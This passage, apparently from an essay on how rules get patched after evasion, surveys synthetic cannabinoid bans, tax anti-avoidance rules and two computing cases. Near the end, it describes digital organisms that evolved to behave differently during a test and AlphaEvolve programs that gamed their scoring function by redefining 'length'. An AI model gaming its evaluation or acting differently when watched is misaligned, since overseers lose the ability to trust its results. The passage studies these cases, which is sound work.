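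Since people judge examples better than they write formulas, another option is to have them only judge examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program keeps a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user a run that one formula allows and another forbids. In one example, the program's current formula requires each pickup to be followed by a delivery at some later step. The program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, and the program discards every formula that allows it. The user never has to write a clause, but a wrong answer could eliminate the right formula.

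## Records of laws and reward rules amended after evasion

Legislators patched rules by hand long before anyone automated the process, and people who evade drug and tax laws have a financial incentive to do so. These cases were not experiments and have no control groups, but some cover decades of amendments. Researchers who evolve computer programs have described similar cases.

### Drug laws and synthetic cannabinoids

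Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs sold as legal replacements for cannabis. Lawmakers want to keep them off the market, but a law that bans compounds by name covers only those it lists. A new compound with the same effect is therefore an exploit, like the unlisted happiness drug in Yudkowsky's story.

In the United States, JWH-018 accounted for 76 percent of the 2,423 herbal products that authorities seized, tested and reported in 2010, according to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*. In March 2011, the Drug Enforcement Administration issued an emergency ban on it and four other named compounds. Other governments began to ban whole classes of compounds, each defined by a general description of chemical structure. Britain introduced its first such definition in 2009 and broadened it in 2012 and 2016. Its advisory council, the ACMD, had recommended class definitions because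 manufacturers could easily evade a list of named compounds by changing a small part of a molecule.

The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2024), counts the synthetic cannabinoids that European countries report for the first time each year.

| Years | New cannabinoids per year | Some legal changes in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 6 | Britain's first class definition |
| 2011–2015 | 27 | A broader British definition, and China's first bans on named cannabinoids |
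| 2016–2020 | 10 | A still broader British definition, and a German class law |
| 2021 | 15 | China's class ban, from July |
| 2022 | 22 | |
| 2023 | 5 | |

*Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* attributes the falling number of new drugs of all kinds mainly to changes in the law, including class bans. The timing fits this explanation, but so many countries changed their laws in these years that the counts can't isolate the effect of any one change.

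Germany's class law took effect in November 2016. *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues, 2022) traces what happened after each change.

| Change to the class law | What appeared outside it |
|---|---|
| November 2016: the law takes effect | A new generation of compounds, including Cumyl-PeGaClone |
| July 2019: a broader definition | Cumyl-CBMICA, which police seized in August 2019 |
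| July 2020: a definition that covers Cumyl-CBMICA and some variants that might have come next | Cumyl-BC-HpMeGaClone-221, which turned up in a test purchase that month |
| July 2021: a definition that covers this compound too | More new compounds shortly afterwards |

The first new compounds arrived only two weeks after the law, according to *“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany*. Cumyl-CBMICA fell just outside a numerical limit in the 2019 definition, and the next compound in the table resembled Cumyl-PeGaClone. Both compounds are close to textbook cases of the nearest unblocked strategy. But producers may have started looking for the next legal compound before each amendment. One drug user told Kühnl and colleagues that suppliers had expected the ban on Cumyl-PeGaClone for six months, had a successor ready and were already developing another.

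The German patches still seem to have had some effect. Seizures suggest that fewer of the new drugs on the market are legal, and Kühnl and colleagues describe the playing field as shrinking. The Munich researchers tested more bodies for synthetic cannabinoids after 2016 but found fewer positive cases. But in surveys of German adults, the share who had used a new drug in the past year was 0.9 percent in both 2015 and 2018.

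### China's class ban

Most of Europe's synthetic cannabinoids come from China, which banned them as a class on 1 July 2021. *From JWH-018 to OXIZIDS*, by Andrews, Jorge and colleagues, reports that new structural groups were on the market less than five months later. Four of the seven cannabinoids that East and Southeast Asian countries first reported in 2021 belonged to a new family called OXIZIDs. The UN's drugs office (UNODC) considers it likely, in *New generation of synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists circumventing legal controls* (2022), that producers developed this family to get around the ban. Other suppliers began selling unfinished compounds for buyers to complete. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) also reports signs that some production was moving to Europe.

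Data on British deaths make the ban look less like a failure than these reports alone do. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, counted the drugs that laboratories found in people whose deaths coroners reported to a national monitoring program. The table lists the most common synthetic cannabinoids since 2017, except AB-FUBINACA, and the year China banned each.

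| Compound | China's ban | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 2018 | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 2021 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 2021 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 2021 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| 4F-MDMB-BICA | 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

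After China banned 5F-ADB by name, it nearly disappeared, but other compounds replaced it. Detections of all synthetic cannabinoids rose from 87 in 2018 to 112 in 2021. After the class ban, they fell to 14 in 2022, and only three of those involved compounds the ban didn't cover. European countries reported 22 new cannabinoids that year, twice as many as in 2020. So the number of exploits rose while the harm fell, at least in Britain, perhaps because producers who had to abandon popular compounds found only weaker, more expensive or harder-to-make substitutes.

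Rock and colleagues caution that they can't prove the ban caused the fall. They considered statistical tests inappropriate because so many laws changed at about the same time. Laboratories don't all screen for the same drugs, so they may also have missed the newest compounds. The data end 18 months after the ban.

Britain had already banned the supply of all these compounds, with little apparent effect, because British dealers were breaking the law. Chinese manufacturers could legally make most of the compounds until China's 2021 ban. That ban worked somewhat like a structural repair, because it reduced what British dealers could buy instead of adding to what they weren't allowed to sell.

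The number of new compounds can also fall while the problem grows. European countries reported 101 new drugs of all kinds in 2014 and 41 in 2022, but the quantity they seized rose from 2.9 to 30.7 tonnes. One stimulant, 3-CMC, made up 19.4 tonnes of the 2022 total. The number of new drugs has since risen from 26 in 2023 to 50 in 2025, according to EUDA (2026).

A ban can also push people toward something worse. Rock and colleagues suggest that users of new stimulants returned to cocaine after Britain outlawed the open sale of those stimulants in 2016. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022. But they had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, so the ban can't explain the whole increase.

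### Bans by similarity and by effect

Some laws, such as the US Federal Analogue Act, cover drugs that are similar to banned ones instead of describing chemical structures in detail. Sellers of synthetic cannabinoids labeled their products "not for human consumption" to avoid prosecution under the Act. A broader definition of similarity would not have stopped them, because they changed the label instead of the drug. Few countries ban drugs by similarity, partly because it leaves people unsure what is illegal.

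Ireland in 2010 and Britain in 2016 went further and banned the supply of psychoactive substances in general, with exemptions. These laws define drugs by their effect on the mind, which is much closer to what lawmakers care about. Kühnl and colleagues review research in which Ireland's law coincided with a decline in disorders related to the new drugs and in drug-related psychiatric admissions, although sellers changed their products to get around it.

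Critics in the same review doubt that anyone can turn "psychoactive" into a workable legal test, and they object to punishing people without regard to how harmful a drug is. The British law also requires evidence that a substance is psychoactive. Rock and colleagues list a synthetic cannabinoid precursor, ADB-INACA, that fell outside the law because nobody had yet proved it was psychoactive.

Class bans can also be too broad. The ACMD's *Barriers to research using SCRAs Report* explains that Britain's 2016 definition accidentally covered many compounds that weren't synthetic cannabinoids. Scientists who used them needed a government license, because the law had put these compounds under its strictest controls. The council recommended a narrower definition in December 2017, and *Circular 009/2019* announced the change. Scientists waited about a year from the start of the ban just for an official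 recommendation, while evaders of the German law needed two weeks to find a gap. Over-restriction can last longer than an exploit because the people it affects have to persuade someone to change the rule.

### Tax laws that refer to purpose

Tax authorities also rely on clauses about purpose, because taxpayers keep finding ways around more specific clauses. In a corporate inversion, for example, an American company puts itself under a foreign parent company to reduce its taxes, while its business continues much as before.

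| What companies did | What the government changed |
|---|---|
| In 1982, McDermott's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in its Panamanian subsidiary. | In 1984, Congress taxed exchanges that used an existing foreign subsidiary. |
| In 1994, Helen of Troy used a new company in Bermuda instead. | The Treasury made shareholders pay tax on their gains from such exchanges. |
| Companies continued to invert, especially around 2000, and accepted the tax on shareholders. | In 2004, Congress treated the foreign parent as American if the old shareholders owned at least 80 percent of it and the group did little business in its new home country. |
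| Companies merged with foreign partners large enough to keep the old shareholders below 80 percent. | From 2014 to 2016, the Treasury changed how to calculate the percentage. |

Pfizer's planned merger with Allergan, an Irish company, would have given Pfizer's shareholders about 56 percent of the new parent, just under the 60 percent at which a milder set of restrictions began. In April 2016, the Treasury announced that it would ignore shares that a foreign partner had recently issued to buy other American companies. This would have raised its shareholders' percentage, and Pfizer abandoned the merger within days. In 2017, Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which made inversions less profitable. Large ones have since been rare, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

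The *economic substance doctrine* lets American courts reject a transaction that follows the wording of the tax law but accomplishes nothing except a lower tax bill. It comes partly from the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory had created a company, used it to pass some shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it after six days. Each step fit the legal definition of a reorganization, but the court found that the company had no business purpose and upheld the higher tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax.

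David Weisbach, a law professor, defends general anti-abuse standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He argues that if the rules tax a rare transaction too lightly, taxpayers will make it common, so a system made only of specific rules has to cover even the strangest cases. With a general standard to catch abuses, lawmakers can leave many of those cases out and keep the rules simpler.

The drawback of requiring economic substance is that judges can disagree about which transactions have it. In 1992, Compaq bought shares that were about to pay a dividend and sold them back about an hour later, mainly to obtain a tax credit. The Tax Court rejected the arrangement in 1999 for lack of economic substance, but an appeals court accepted it in 2001. By then, Congress had dealt with this particular scheme with an ordinary patch requiring investors to hold such shares for at least 16 days to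 claim the credit.

Other countries' general anti-avoidance rules also need patches. Australia amended its rule in 2013, after taxpayers won cases by arguing that they wouldn't have made any taxable transaction without the scheme. Britain's rule, also from 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable. This protects ordinary tax planning but also leaves room for merely questionable schemes. It is hard to measure how well these rules work because nobody can count the schemes they deterred.

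### Digital organisms that hid from a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, gives one of the clearest accounts of repeated patching. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying small programs that copied themselves, with occasional mutations. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

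Copying speeds leveled off for a while and then started to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop copying themselves during the test. Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and its exact copies didn't have to take it.

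Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast organisms copied themselves in the main environment and deleting any that did so faster than their ancestors. This removed the separate test that the organisms had been exploiting, which the first patch had only made harder to recognize.

This case proves that blind mutation and selection can evade a sequence of patches. It also suggests what a successor exploit can look like, since both exploits involved behaving differently during the test. But it is weak evidence about how often patches fail, because there would have been little to report if Ofria's first patch had worked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 similar anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers and notes that such stories are seldom formally documented. A collection of surprising failures would look much the same whether patches usually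 hold or rarely do. The drug agencies' counts are less selective because they include every new compound that countries report, but they can't include compounds that a ban discouraged someone from making.

### What AlphaEvolve users reported

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify programs and a scoring function identifies the best ones. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used it for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring function, but some of its programs still exploited it. One created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. Users said that closing such loopholes took a lot of effort and that apparent progress often came from cheating.

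The developers listed common exploits in a prompt for a language model, which reviewed each experiment before it began. Bäuerle and colleagues report that this review caught common exploits, though others still appeared during the runs. They don't say how many it caught or missed, and they acknowledge that evidence that their tools work is limited. The review takes few resources compared with a run that can last several days, so it could be worthwhile even if it catches only familiar mistakes. Users also tried short runs first and restarted with a revised experiment when they saw a problem.

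Some revisions were meant to guide the search better, not to block exploits. One mathematician was looking for hyperplanes that would cut every edge of a shape, but the score gave the search too little guidance. The mathematician considered giving credit for cutting most edges, but warned that a 99 percent solution might be very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions without ending on one.

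Bäuerle and colleagues also found that users often worked out what they wanted only after seeing some results. The proof that patching ends within n rounds assumes that the author's intent stays the same. If it changes, a result the author accepted in one round may count as an exploit in the next, even though neither the program nor the scoring function has changed.
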